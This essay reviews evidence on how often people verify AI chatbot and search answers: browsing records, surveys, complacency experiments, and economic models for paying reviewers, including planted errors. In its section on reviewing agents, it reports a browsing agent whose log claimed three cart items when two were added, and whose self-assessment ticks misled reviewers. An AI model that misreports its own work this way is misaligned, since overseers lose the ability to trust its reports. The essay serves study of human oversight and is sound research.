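Users questioned Claude's reasoning less often when it produced a finished piece of work, but this wasn't because they put in less effort. They were more likely to state their goal, specify a format and ask for revisions. Across the whole sample, 17.9% of users who asked for revisions also questioned Claude's reasoning, compared with 3.2% of those who didn't, so one would expect more questioning when Claude produced finished work.

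Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no further scrutiny, but it also gives two less troubling explanations. Accuracy may matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing a web page. People may also check the work outside the conversation, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague. A programmer who runs Claude's code, sees it fail and fixes it herself has checked it better than one who types "are you sure?", but her check doesn't appear in the conversation.

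The 8.7% figure is the share of conversations with visible checking, not the share of answers that people verify. A conversation with twenty claims counts once whether the user checked one of them or all of them. The sample also includes only conversations with several exchanges, and Anthropic thinks its users were probably more comfortable with AI than most people.

### Web searches after people adopt a chatbot

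If people check a chatbot's answers by searching the web, their searches should show it. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, tracked 2,041 US desktop users who took up a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. They dated adoption to the first of three consecutive weeks of use, and compared each group of adopters with people who would adopt later. Before adoption, the average user made 32.7 searches a week. Afterwards, the estimated changes were:

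| Weeks since adoption | Change in weekly searches |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | +18.4 |
| 3 to 19 | −0.3 (no detectable change) |
| 20 to 47 | −7.1 |

The final drop is 21.7% of the earlier average, a rough estimate with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 14 fewer searches a week. Searches containing a question word fell by a third, while searches for just the name of a website did not change significantly.

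UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* suggests that the delay may have occurred because users spent the first five months finding out which questions a chatbot handled well, and only then stopped double-checking its answers with a web search. Padilla and colleagues also call the delay a learning period, but they describe people learning to use chatbots in place of search engines, and the magazine added the idea that users were double-checking answers.

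Researchers can't tell from browsing records whether a chatbot user who searches Google less has stopped checking the chatbot's answers or has started asking it questions they used to search for. Suppose a woman who makes 33 searches a week starts asking a chatbot seven of her questions and checks each answer on Google. She still makes 33 searches, but when she stops checking, she makes 26. Her brother also makes 33 searches a week, and for five months he uses the chatbot only to draft emails. He then starts asking it seven of his questions, never checks the answers, and also drops to 26 searches. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would need to know what each person asked the chatbot, but the records contain only the visit to its website.

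The delay could have other causes. Habits change slowly, and chatbots improved during the period, with GPT-4 arriving in March 2023. The people observed after week 20 are also a different group from those observed in week 3, because the observations stop in October 2023 and only people who had adopted by about mid-June could contribute to the later estimate. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the researchers got statistically similar results when they left out the earliest adopters.

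The jump in searches in the first three weeks is at least as consistent with double-checking as the flat period after it. Padilla and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to their definition of adoption, which selects weeks when people were busy at their computers. Visits to email, shopping and news sites also rose in those weeks, by about 23%, but searches rose by 56% even after the researchers adjusted for that activity. Some of the extra searches could have been checks, and others could have come from a new job or course that had led people to try a chatbot.

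Later studies also found that searches rose at first. Shi and colleagues report that searches rose for the first four weeks among 1,008 households that adopted ChatGPT, then fell to about 39% below the earlier average by weeks 20 to 30. They cite *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) as also finding a short-lived rise. In Shi and colleagues' data, searches fell sooner among households that adopted ChatGPT after anyone could use its web search without an account. This could be because people were getting answers from ChatGPT that they used to get from Google, or because the links in ChatGPT's answers made a separate search to check them seem unnecessary.

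### What people say they do

People report much more checking when asked directly. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt*, and 84.6% said they cross-checked answers against an outside source. Google was the most common source (64.5%), followed by academic or other authoritative databases (24.1%) and Wikipedia (13.9%). The typical respondent used only one source.

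The 84.6% is the share of people who verify answers, not the share of answers they verify. The researchers counted anyone who named an outside source as a verifier, so someone who checks one answer in fifty counts the same as someone who checks them all. They recruited respondents through social media advertising and through university, professional and technology networks. Over 95% of respondents were under 35 and about 85% had at least some higher education, so the sample doesn't represent AI users in either country.

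The survey is more informative about who checks. Among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% said they verified, compared with 80.8% of everyone else. Under the basic rule, people who think errors are more common have more reason to check. People who complained of slow loading or a weak signal were a little less likely to say they verified (80.7%, compared with 87.2% of everyone else). That difference could be due to chance, but we would expect a difference in this direction if a poor connection makes checking harder.

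Checking a chatbot's answer only on Google has become riskier since AI Overviews arrived, because the user may read another AI-written answer at the top of the page and stop there. If both models drew on the same mistaken web page, she will become more confident in the error.

Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) surveyed people in 27 markets. Among those who used chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, according to Press Gazette, with a range from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Only 9% of everyone surveyed used chatbots for news, so the share of all respondents who said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot was 4%, compared with 19% for search engines.

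Fewer than half of the chatbot users who clicked through (44%) said they did so to verify the news, while 51% wanted more detail and 43% wanted to find out about the source. People could give more than one reason. Users of search engines and social media were less likely to mention verification, so a click from a chatbot is somewhat better evidence of checking than a click from a search page.

An earlier survey in six countries, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), covered AI answers in search engines. A third of people said they consistently clicked the source links, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Many said they verified answers about health and politics, where an error could do them more harm.

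*Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK study that the polling company Ipsos carried out for the AOP, a publishers' association. After seeing a response, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search. Publishers lose money when people don't click, so they have an interest in the result, and people may click less often in practice than they said they would in the test.

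The Ipsos study also suggests that frequent users check less. About a quarter of people who used AI Mode monthly finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves takes this as a sign that familiarity makes people complacent. Equally, people who find the answers good enough may become daily users, or daily users may ask easier questions. About a third of people who completely distrusted a source saw no need to click, as did about a third of those who completely trusted it, though probably only the second group was relying on the answer.

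### Comparing reports with records

Much of the gap between what people say they do (84.6% in Oyemike and colleagues) and what they do (1% in Pew) comes from a difference in units. Someone who opens a source in 5% of her chatbot sessions, and has 20 sessions a month, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of opening at least one source in a month. She can truthfully say that she checks AI answers, even though she opens no source in 95% of her sessions.

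Even in closer comparisons, people say they click more often than recorded clicks suggest. In the Ipsos study, 34% said they would click a media link on a page with an AI Overview. In Pew's data, people clicked either an ordinary result or a link in the summary on about 9% of visits. Similarly, 42% of chatbot news users say they always or often click through, but 74.4% of ChatGPT households had no recorded click in ten months. These are different people in different countries, and the household data cover only desktop computers and include all uses of ChatGPT, not just news. But such differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

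Survey respondents therefore probably overstate how often they check. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the 2026 news survey, says in Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people may not remember what they did, or may give the answer that sounds better. Nobody can tell from these studies how large the overstatement is, because none of them compares people's answers with those same people's records. Pew or Comscore, the company behind the household data, could measure it by asking panel members how often they check and comparing their answers with their records for that month.

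### What a good measure would record

Clicks would be a poor measure of checking even if every click were recorded. The town official who opened the study behind her street-light briefing would have been counted as checking even if she had missed the error. A homeowner who calls the shop to ask about a sealant has made a good check, but click data would miss it.

The number of answers worth checking is also unknown. Suppose that of 100 people who see a search summary, 40 ignore it, 30 already know enough to judge it and 20 have almost nothing at stake. That leaves 10 with a reason to check. If one of them clicks a source to check and three others check in some other way, the click rate is 1%, but 40% of the people with a reason to check do so. If the only click comes from somebody who wants more detail and nobody checks, the click rate is still 1%, but the checking rate is zero.

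Not everyone would be better off checking more. If opening a source and reading the passage takes a minute, the check costs 50 cents for someone whose time is worth $30 an hour. If 5% of answers are wrong and a check has an 80% chance of catching an error, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost that person more than $12.50, and many searches have less than that at stake.

A better measure would cover the answers that people relied on, or would have relied on if they hadn't checked. For each answer, researchers would record what depended on it, what evidence the user compared it with, on or off the screen, and how long that took. An independent audit would then establish whether the answer was right, and researchers would record whether the user noticed any error. The most useful figure would be the share of wrong answers that people caught before acting on them.

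Ranking people by the share of errors they catch can give quite different results from ranking them by how often they click through to sources. Consider two hypothetical offices that each receive 1,000 AI answers, 50 of them wrong, and that detect 80% of the wrong answers they check. The first office opens the sources for 100 answers chosen at random, of which five are wrong, and catches four. The second opens the sources for only 50 answers but picks ones that look doubtful, of which 25 are wrong, and catches 20. The second office catches five times as many errors with half as many checks.

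Pew, Anthropic, and Shi and colleagues could not calculate how often people catch wrong answers, because they didn't know which answers were wrong. Auditing thousands of real conversations would be expensive, and many users wouldn't want a stranger reading theirs. Experimenters avoid both problems by planting errors in answers and seeing who catches them, but people may be less careful with an invented task than with their own.

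## Complacency and reasonable trust

People are complacent when they check less than their own stakes and the system's error rate warrant, so a low checking rate doesn't by itself show complacency. By the rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, the homeowner is complacent if she skips her check when 5% of answers like hers are wrong, but not when only 2% are. At 2% she will still buy the wrong sealant one time in fifty, but skipping the check is a sensible decision even on those occasions.

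If the check is worthwhile only because of the risk to her neighbour's ceiling, she may be treating him badly by skipping it, but she isn't complacent. Helping her judge her own interests better would not protect him.

People can check too little for two different reasons. Someone who thinks that 1% of answers are wrong, when 5% are, will skip checks that she would make if she knew the true rate. If she had no way of learning it, her trust was reasonable, though misplaced. Someone else may know the true rate and still start skimming after forty answers. Better information about the error rate could help the first person but would do little for the second.

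### Watching reliable machines

Psychologists studied the second problem in factories and cockpits long before chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge noted that engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing so properly. Drawing on earlier experiments, she wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop monitoring equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

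Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. She also saw that attention would not always be enough. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The town official was in a similar position when she read a briefing that looked reasonable but gave the wrong payback period.

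Inattention isn't always complacency in the sense used here. Even a tiny chance of a fault that could destroy a chemical plant justifies looking for it, so an inattentive operator there is making a mistake. An employee who skims a chatbot's minutes of a routine meeting may be just as inattentive without making one. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Their other work then suffers when they watch the machine, and that loss is part of *c*.

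We can call such a person complacent only if we know how often she should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates this for people in a flight simulator who have several tasks, one of them automated, by assigning a cost to each way of dividing their attention. When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, it showed costlier monitoring among people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable. But the model's best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas the *p* × *d* × *L* rule allows less checking as errors become rarer, so a person can be complacent by one standard but not the other.

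### Why people miss rare errors

Even people who keep looking miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly in searches of images, because some jobs involve looking for things that are rarely there. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* estimates that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage search in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, despite their training.

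As targets become rarer, people searching images become less willing to report one, decide sooner that there is nothing to find, and look at fewer of the objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

Reporting fewer suspicious drafts can be sensible when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer of AI-written drafts notices an oddity that is 20 times as common in wrong drafts as in right ones. If half of all drafts are wrong, a draft with this oddity is 95% likely to be wrong. If only 1% are wrong, it is 17% likely to be. A reviewer who reports only drafts that are more likely wrong than right will therefore stop reporting this kind of draft when errors become that rare, even though the oddity is the same. But if a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, she should report any draft that is more than 9% likely to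 be wrong, including this one. Ending the search for errors early is harder to justify, unless the time saved is worth more than finding the errors she would miss.

In the rule, *d* falls as *p* falls. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of errors when half the drafts are wrong and 40% when 1% are. In 1,000 drafts, the number of errors she misses falls from 50 to 4, so the finished work still improves. But an employer who tested her when half the drafts were wrong, and assumed she would still miss 10%, would expect her to miss only one.

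People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. Bainbridge had warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Employers can instead plant errors in the reviewer's queue without changing the machine, or pay reviewers for the errors they catch.

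This is indirect evidence about reading, because a wrong electricity price doesn't stand out from other numbers the way a knife stands out from a hairdryer. A reader who searches longer won't find the error unless she knows what to compare the price with.

### Three experiments on cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10.

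Participants with AI access could put each question to a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and with a short explanation each time. About half its answers were wrong. The participants answered this share of questions correctly:

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
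|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. When the chatbot was right, their accuracy was 25 points higher than without AI, and when it was wrong, their accuracy was about 14 points lower. Participants consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%.

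The 79.8% overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answer was the one the question already tempts people to give. People without AI got more than half of the answers wrong, so some who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

Access to the chatbot also raised accuracy overall. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If people behaved the same way, a chatbot would improve their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. The average participant would therefore have done worse by ignoring the chatbot, though using it and checking its answers might have been better still.

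In the second experiment, which had 485 participants, some people had 30 seconds for each question. Without AI, their accuracy was 32.6%, versus 46.9% for people with no time limit. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure still answered 71.3% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. A short deadline leaves less time for checking, so even a careful person would do less of it.

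In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they had asked for, compared with 20.0% in the group without bonus or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

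Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The bonus increases *L*, and the feedback helps people estimate *p*. The difference matters to employers because a bonus costs money, while feedback requires someone who knows the right answer.

Even with both the bonus and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they had asked for. For many people, this may have been the right choice rather than complacency. People with the bonus and feedback solved an average of 64% of questions when they had no AI. If half the chatbot's answers are wrong and catching one earns 20 cents, someone with that success rate gains about 0.5 × 0.64 × 20 = 6.4 cents by working the question out herself, leaving aside the lottery. At $12 an hour, that is worth 19 seconds of her time. In the groups with no bonus, nothing depended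 on the answer except the satisfaction of getting it right.

People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be justified. The term only describes behaviour, so calling that behaviour complacency requires a further judgement about whether deferring was worthwhile.

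### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People can also protect themselves from a doubtful answer, without checking it, by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to do so. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

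In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. The AI must therefore have replaced some answers that people knew or could have worked out, as well as answering questions they would have declined. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence with no money at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

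In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In the first, the payments had no detectable effect on how often people declined, but participants asked for advice less often (4.93 times in six questions instead of 5.44), and those with AI got 17% right instead of 10%. The next experiment reminded participants of the payments before every question. Among those with AI, the share of questions declined rose from 2% to 8% and the share answered correctly rose from 11% to 16%. Among those without it, the share declined rose from 32% to 41%. The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as a search page does, and the results were similar.

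Contrary to Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction, AI did not weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline. Money made people slightly more cautious whether or not they had AI, but it closed little of the gap between the two groups.

People with AI and reminders got 16% of the questions right and about 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of 36 cents over six questions under the payment rule. People without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost only 3 cents. Declining took no more time than answering, so unlike Shaw and Nave's participants, the people with AI can't have been saving effort by accepting a bad answer. If they made a mistake, it was in judging how likely the AI was to be right.

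### Habits that pay elsewhere

The main objection to treating either set of experiments as evidence of complacency is that both systems were wrong far more often than the ones people normally use. Even on Artificial Analysis's hard factual questions, the three models compared earlier gave wrong answers at most about a fifth of the time. In one set of experiments about half the answers were wrong, and in the other nearly all were. People who follow a chatbot in an experiment may be applying a habit that works well with everyday chatbots.

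The objection is strong for the film questions. Under the payment rule, participants gain on average by answering whenever their answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A participant who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time expects to gain 6 cents by accepting its answer and nothing by declining. She will lose money, but only because the researchers picked questions on which the model fails. Leading models often answered most of the same questions correctly, though all three that the researchers tried failed on the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues chose a failing model so that people couldn't be relying on a good tool. They note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when AI is usually right.

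A habit should change when the evidence does, however, and participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment got feedback after each question. Suppose someone starts out 98% sure that the chatbot is an ordinary one that is wrong 5% of the time, and gives a 2% chance to its being a bad one that is wrong half the time. If its first answer is wrong, she should raise that 2% to about 17%. If the next is wrong too, she should raise it to 67%. Since half the answers were wrong, many participants would have had good reason for doubt before the seventh question. The 42.3% rejection rate averages over early questions, when trust was still reasonable, and later ones, when it was less so. A separate rate for the last few questions would be better evidence of complacency.

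The first two experiments gave no such feedback, so they show how readily people follow an unfamiliar chatbot, but not whether they keep following one they know is bad. In the film experiments, small payments made people consult the AI less and do better, which shows that relying on it is partly a choice. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked elsewhere for the answer, so the experiments can't show whether people checked more.

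Experimenters have a practical reason to use systems that are often wrong. With seven questions each, 1,000 participants would see about 350 wrong answers in total at a 5% error rate, compared with 3,500 at 50%. But the rare-error effect suggests that someone who catches a fifth of the wrong answers when half the answers are wrong might catch a smaller share when only one in twenty is. The high error rates therefore probably exaggerate how much people lose by following AI, and they may understate the share of its errors that people miss.

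### Warnings and citations

Deployers often respond to this risk with a warning that the AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues find that these general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard ChatGPT warning had no detectable effect on how medical students took ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. Spearing and colleagues found that telling people that AI is an unreliable source lowered their general trust in it, but specific pieces of AI misinformation influenced them as much as before.

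The basic rule suggests why. The homeowner should check when more than about 3.1% of answers are wrong, and a warning that errors are possible doesn't help her judge whether the error rate is above that. The warning also appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help her choose which to check. Companies may post it partly to protect themselves in court, and the same companies may advertise the system as reliable.

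A warning that makes people rely less on all AI advice, good or bad, isn't necessarily an improvement. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic and estimation problems and tried three remedies: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but people generally didn't get better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. Some became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

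In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes checking cheaper, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge. If a link to the right page of the data sheet cut the cost of the homeowner's check from $5 to 50 cents, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.3%.

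The gain depends on people opening the link, which Pew's browsing data suggest they rarely do. Most of the experiments in the review measured reliance, not checking, so they can't show how citations work. Some readers may open the source and find the error. Others might trust a claim just because it has a citation, which would be dangerous when the source is real but doesn't support the claim.

Specific descriptions of where a system fails also look promising, though fewer studies have tested them. Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Suppose the retailer's chatbot is wrong 21% of the time on the fifth of questions that are about temperature limits, and 1% of the time on the rest. The overall rate is still 5%. Checking all 100 answers costs $500 and prevents an average of $800 in losses. Checking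 only the 20 about temperature costs $100 and prevents an average of $672. A customer who knows where the chatbot fails can therefore gain $572 instead of $300.

### Reviewing an agent's work

When an AI agent opens websites and fills in forms for someone, there is more to check than a single answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, records its steps with screenshots.

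In the first study, participants found the agent's log long and repetitive, and they missed small but important errors. One asked for garlic puffs and fries to go with a pizza. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. Reading the log does not count as a check in this report, because the log was part of the agent's own output. When participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts produced a wrong answer.

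The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and they often defended a wrong answer by saying the process looked reasonable. The researchers then built a display that lists what the task required and what the agent assumed, and links each item to the relevant screenshot or text. In the third study, each participant judged four finished tasks with the new display and four with the old one, and half of the agent's results were wrong.

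When participants correctly identified a wrong result, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Their judgements were right 77.1% of the time with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference of only two judgements out of 48. The percentages and average ratings imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer right results.

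Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong result, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. With 12 participants, all these estimates are rough, and the range for the time saved includes zero. The setting may also have hidden a benefit of the new display, because participants could use the browser freely and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

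The new display may have lowered *c* in the rule, but it didn't raise *d*. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted based on the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think these ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

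## Paying people to stay attentive

An employer usually can't see how carefully someone reviews AI-written work. Suppose an insurer has a model draft letters to claimants, and 1% of the drafts are wrong. One reviewer compares each letter with the claim file and catches 80% of the errors, while another glances at the letters and approves them all. In a batch of 100 letters, the careful reviewer lets no errors through 82% of the time and the careless one 37% of the time. A clean batch is therefore weak evidence of care, and the insurer would have to recheck all 100 letters to know that it was clean. If 10% of drafts were wrong, the careful reviewer would let through an average of two errors per batch and the careless one ten, so the insurer could tell them apart much sooner.

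Economists call this problem moral hazard, which occurs when a person takes too little care because someone else bears the loss or can't observe the effort. The insurer pays for most of the damage from a wrong letter, while the reviewer does all the work of reading it. If he skims, he may be checking as much as his own stakes warrant rather than being complacent. The usual remedy is to raise his stakes by paying him more when the work is right.

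### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study operations at the Wharton School, showed in 2025 that paying people to stay attentive becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes three ways they say a rational firm may respond, even when people and AI working together would serve it best. The firm can limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

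A model by Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, shows where the expense comes from. The AI is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. In their simplest example, he catches a share *e* of the errors, and his effort costs him *e*²/2. If we measure this in dollars, full effort catches every error and costs him 50 cents, or a minute of his time at $30 an hour. If the employer pays *R* for each correct output, the reviewer's expected gain is

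*R* × (1 − *p* × (1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2

Raising *e* slightly adds *R* × *p* to his pay for each unit of extra effort and costs him *e*. He stops where the two are equal, at *e* = *R* × *p*. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay $5 per correct output if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time:

| AI error rate | Pay per correct output | Expected pay per 1,000 outputs | Errors caught per 1,000 | Pay per error caught |
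|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4,750 | 50 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | $49,750 | 5 | $9,950 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499,750 | 0.5 | $999,500 |

Nearly all of this money goes to the reviewer for outputs that the AI got right by itself. Each time errors become ten times rarer, the pay per output rises tenfold. Since there are also fewer errors to catch, the pay per error caught rises about a hundredfold.

All three of the firm's responses can make sense in this example. Suppose a wrong letter costs the insurer $5,000. With a model that errs 1% of the time, the insurer loses an average of $50 a letter if nobody checks, and pays $100 a letter for full effort. With an older model that errs 10% of the time, full effort costs only $10 a letter and catches every error, so the insurer does best to put off the upgrade, or to choose the worse model if it is buying for the first time. If a wrong letter costs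 only $500, the better model without checking is cheapest, at $5 a letter. But if the insurer could see the reviewer's effort, it could have the better model and full checking for 50 cents a letter.

The paradox depends on the assumption in Yin and colleagues' model that pay can't fall below zero, which prevents employers from fining reviewers. If the insurer could fine the reviewer $50 for each wrong letter he missed, the reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.5 at an error rate of 1%. He would expect to pay 25 cents a letter in fines, so base pay of 37.5 cents would cover the fines and his effort. After collecting the fines, the insurer would spend 12.5 cents a letter on average. But few people would take a job that pays cents per letter and charges $50 for a mistake, and employment law may forbid such fines.

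Wharton's summary also suggests that it would be cheaper to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the model's overall error rate is 1%, but all its errors are in the tenth of letters that concern flood damage. Those letters have a 10% error rate, so the insurer can pay $5 for each correct flood letter and nothing extra for the rest. This catches as many errors as before, but the average cost across all letters falls from almost $50 to about 48 cents a letter.

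### Other ways to pay for accuracy

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond their example. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs and reviewers are indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort is at least some constant divided by *p*. They treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

They also prove a result for any pay rule that depends only on which outputs are correct and never pays less when more of them are. Such rules include random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy, and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. The required pay still grows without limit as the error rate *p* approaches zero, which they call incentive collapse. For reviewers who are indifferent to risk, however, the minimum they prove grows only in proportion to log(1/*p*). When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, this minimum triples,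 while the pay required under a rule proportional to accuracy rises a hundredfold.

The proof of the general result requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate. An employer who knows *p* and adjusts the rule to it can pay much less for the same effort. Suppose the insurer pays nothing for individual letters but $82 for each batch of 100 without an error. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer again does best with an effort of 0.5, and he earns the bonus 61% of the time. The insurer spends about 50 cents a letter instead of almost $50, because the reviewer can lose the bonus for the whole batch by missing one error.

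If the error rate fell to 0.1%, the batch would have to grow to about 1,000 letters to keep the cost at 50 cents. The insurer also has to find out whether every letter in the batch was right, which is the work it hired the reviewer to do. It may be able to wait for complaints if claimants notice when a letter understates what they are owed. A law firm can't rely on complaints about its memoranda, because errors in them may never be discovered.

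### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to pay reviewers for catching errors that the employer has planted. In a random share ρ of tasks, the employer makes the AI's output wrong, knowing what the right answer is. It pays a bonus *b* whenever the reviewer corrects one of these outputs. The reviewer knows the share and the bonus but not which tasks contain plants, so in the simple example he chooses

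*e* = ρ × *b*

If errors are planted in 5% of letters and the bonus is $10 for each one caught, the checker's effort is 0.5, so he catches half of them. His expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 = 25 cents a letter. It stays at 25 cents whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.01%, because the incentive no longer depends on the AI's own mistakes.

Planting errors in 1% of letters and paying $50 for each one caught would produce the same effort at the same average cost. The insurer would have fewer errors to prepare, but a reviewer who dislikes risk would value a small chance of $50 at less than its average payout. Somebody must also verify the right answer for each planted error. If that takes $4 of staff time, planting errors in 5% of letters adds 20 cents per letter.

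The scheme also protects the employer against reviewers who overrate the AI. If the error rate is 1% but the reviewer believes it is 0.5%, paying him $50 per correct letter yields an effort of only 0.25. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows that workers who overrate an AI can withdraw so much effort that a more capable model makes the combined work worse. With planted errors, the reviewer's effort depends on what he believes ρ is, and the employer can tell him its value.

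### Plants that reviewers recognise

The reviewer has a reason to check ordinary letters only if he can't tell them from the planted ones. Suppose half the plants are so clumsy that he spots them at a glance. Of every 100 letters, 97.5 then look ordinary, and 2.5 of those contain a plant. The chance that an ordinary-looking letter earns him a bonus is therefore about 2.6%, and his effort on it falls to 0.26. The insurer now pays 31 cents a letter instead of 25, because the obvious plants earn him easy bonuses. It might also conclude that he is doing well because he catches 63% of the planted errors, although he catches only 26% of the real ones.

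Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted errors convincing. The employer can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes that the AI wouldn't make. Or it can reuse genuine AI errors that people caught in the past. These look natural, but the employer needs a supply of them, and that supply leaves out any errors that nobody caught.

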